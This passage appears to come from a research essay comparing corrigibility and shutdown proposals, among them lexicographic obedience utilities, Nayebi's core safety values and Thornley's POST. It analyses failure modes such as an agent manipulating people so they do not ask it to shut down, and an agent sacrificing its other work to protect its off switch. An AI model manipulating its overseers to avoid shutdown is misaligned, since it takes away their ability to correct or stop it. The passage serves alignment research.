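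Benavoli and colleagues therefore use a lexicographic utility. The robot first compares options by whether they follow the shutdown instruction and considers task value only to break ties, so no amount of task value can make up for disobedience.

If the robot's first score marks down every way of resisting, and it judges its task by expected value, it gives the desired answer in all three cases in the table. It can do this because it uses two things that the pairs leave out, namely which option counts as resisting and how likely each length is. Its preferences are also complete, so it needs no special rule for handling gaps. (Benavoli and colleagues note that lexicographic rankings can be combined with incomplete preferences.)

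But the first score in their model covers only obedience. Suppose the paperclip agent can talk people out of asking it to shut down by giving up one clip. It will obey whatever they ask, so both options are equal on the first score. It then chooses by the second score, and it expects 1.8 clips if it talks them out of asking and 1.2 if it doesn't. It therefore manipulates them, whereas a neutral agent would not give up the clip. The problem doesn't arise in their model, because the person's instruction is fixed before the robot acts and the value of the task doesn't depend on whether the robot is running.

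One response is to add more layers. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives separate scores to obeying commands and to keeping the off switch working, and puts both above the ordinary task. *The Oversight Game* (2025) notes that, unlike some earlier accounts of safe shutdown, this framework, by Nayebi, doesn't need the agent to be uncertain about its preferences. A layer that protects the switch forbids the agent from disabling it, but doesn't by itself forbid influencing whether anyone wants to use it.

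Absolute priorities also work badly when outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues point out that a robot with "do not kill" at the top of its list might refuse to drive, because every journey carries a small risk of a fatal accident. They think shutdown is easier, since the instruction is clear and people can prepare for the consequences, as when a pilot takes over from an autopilot. That helps if the robot can simply obey, but if its off switch fails 1% of the time and it could reduce that to 0.9% by abandoning all its other work, a strict priority requires it to do so. A neutral agent makes the opposite mistake, since it would give up nothing to make shutdown more reliable.

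The two proposals also differ in how much designers have to teach. Benavoli and colleagues warn that if the training data leaves out what the person asked for, the robot will learn to prefer either staying on or shutting down, whichever is more common in the data. They suggest building the priority in and learning only the task score from data, but leave open how to do this. Thornley criticises earlier proposals by Stuart Armstrong and Koen Holtman for specifying a utility function without a way to train an agent to have it. POST has a training method that doesn't require designers to decide what counts as resistance.
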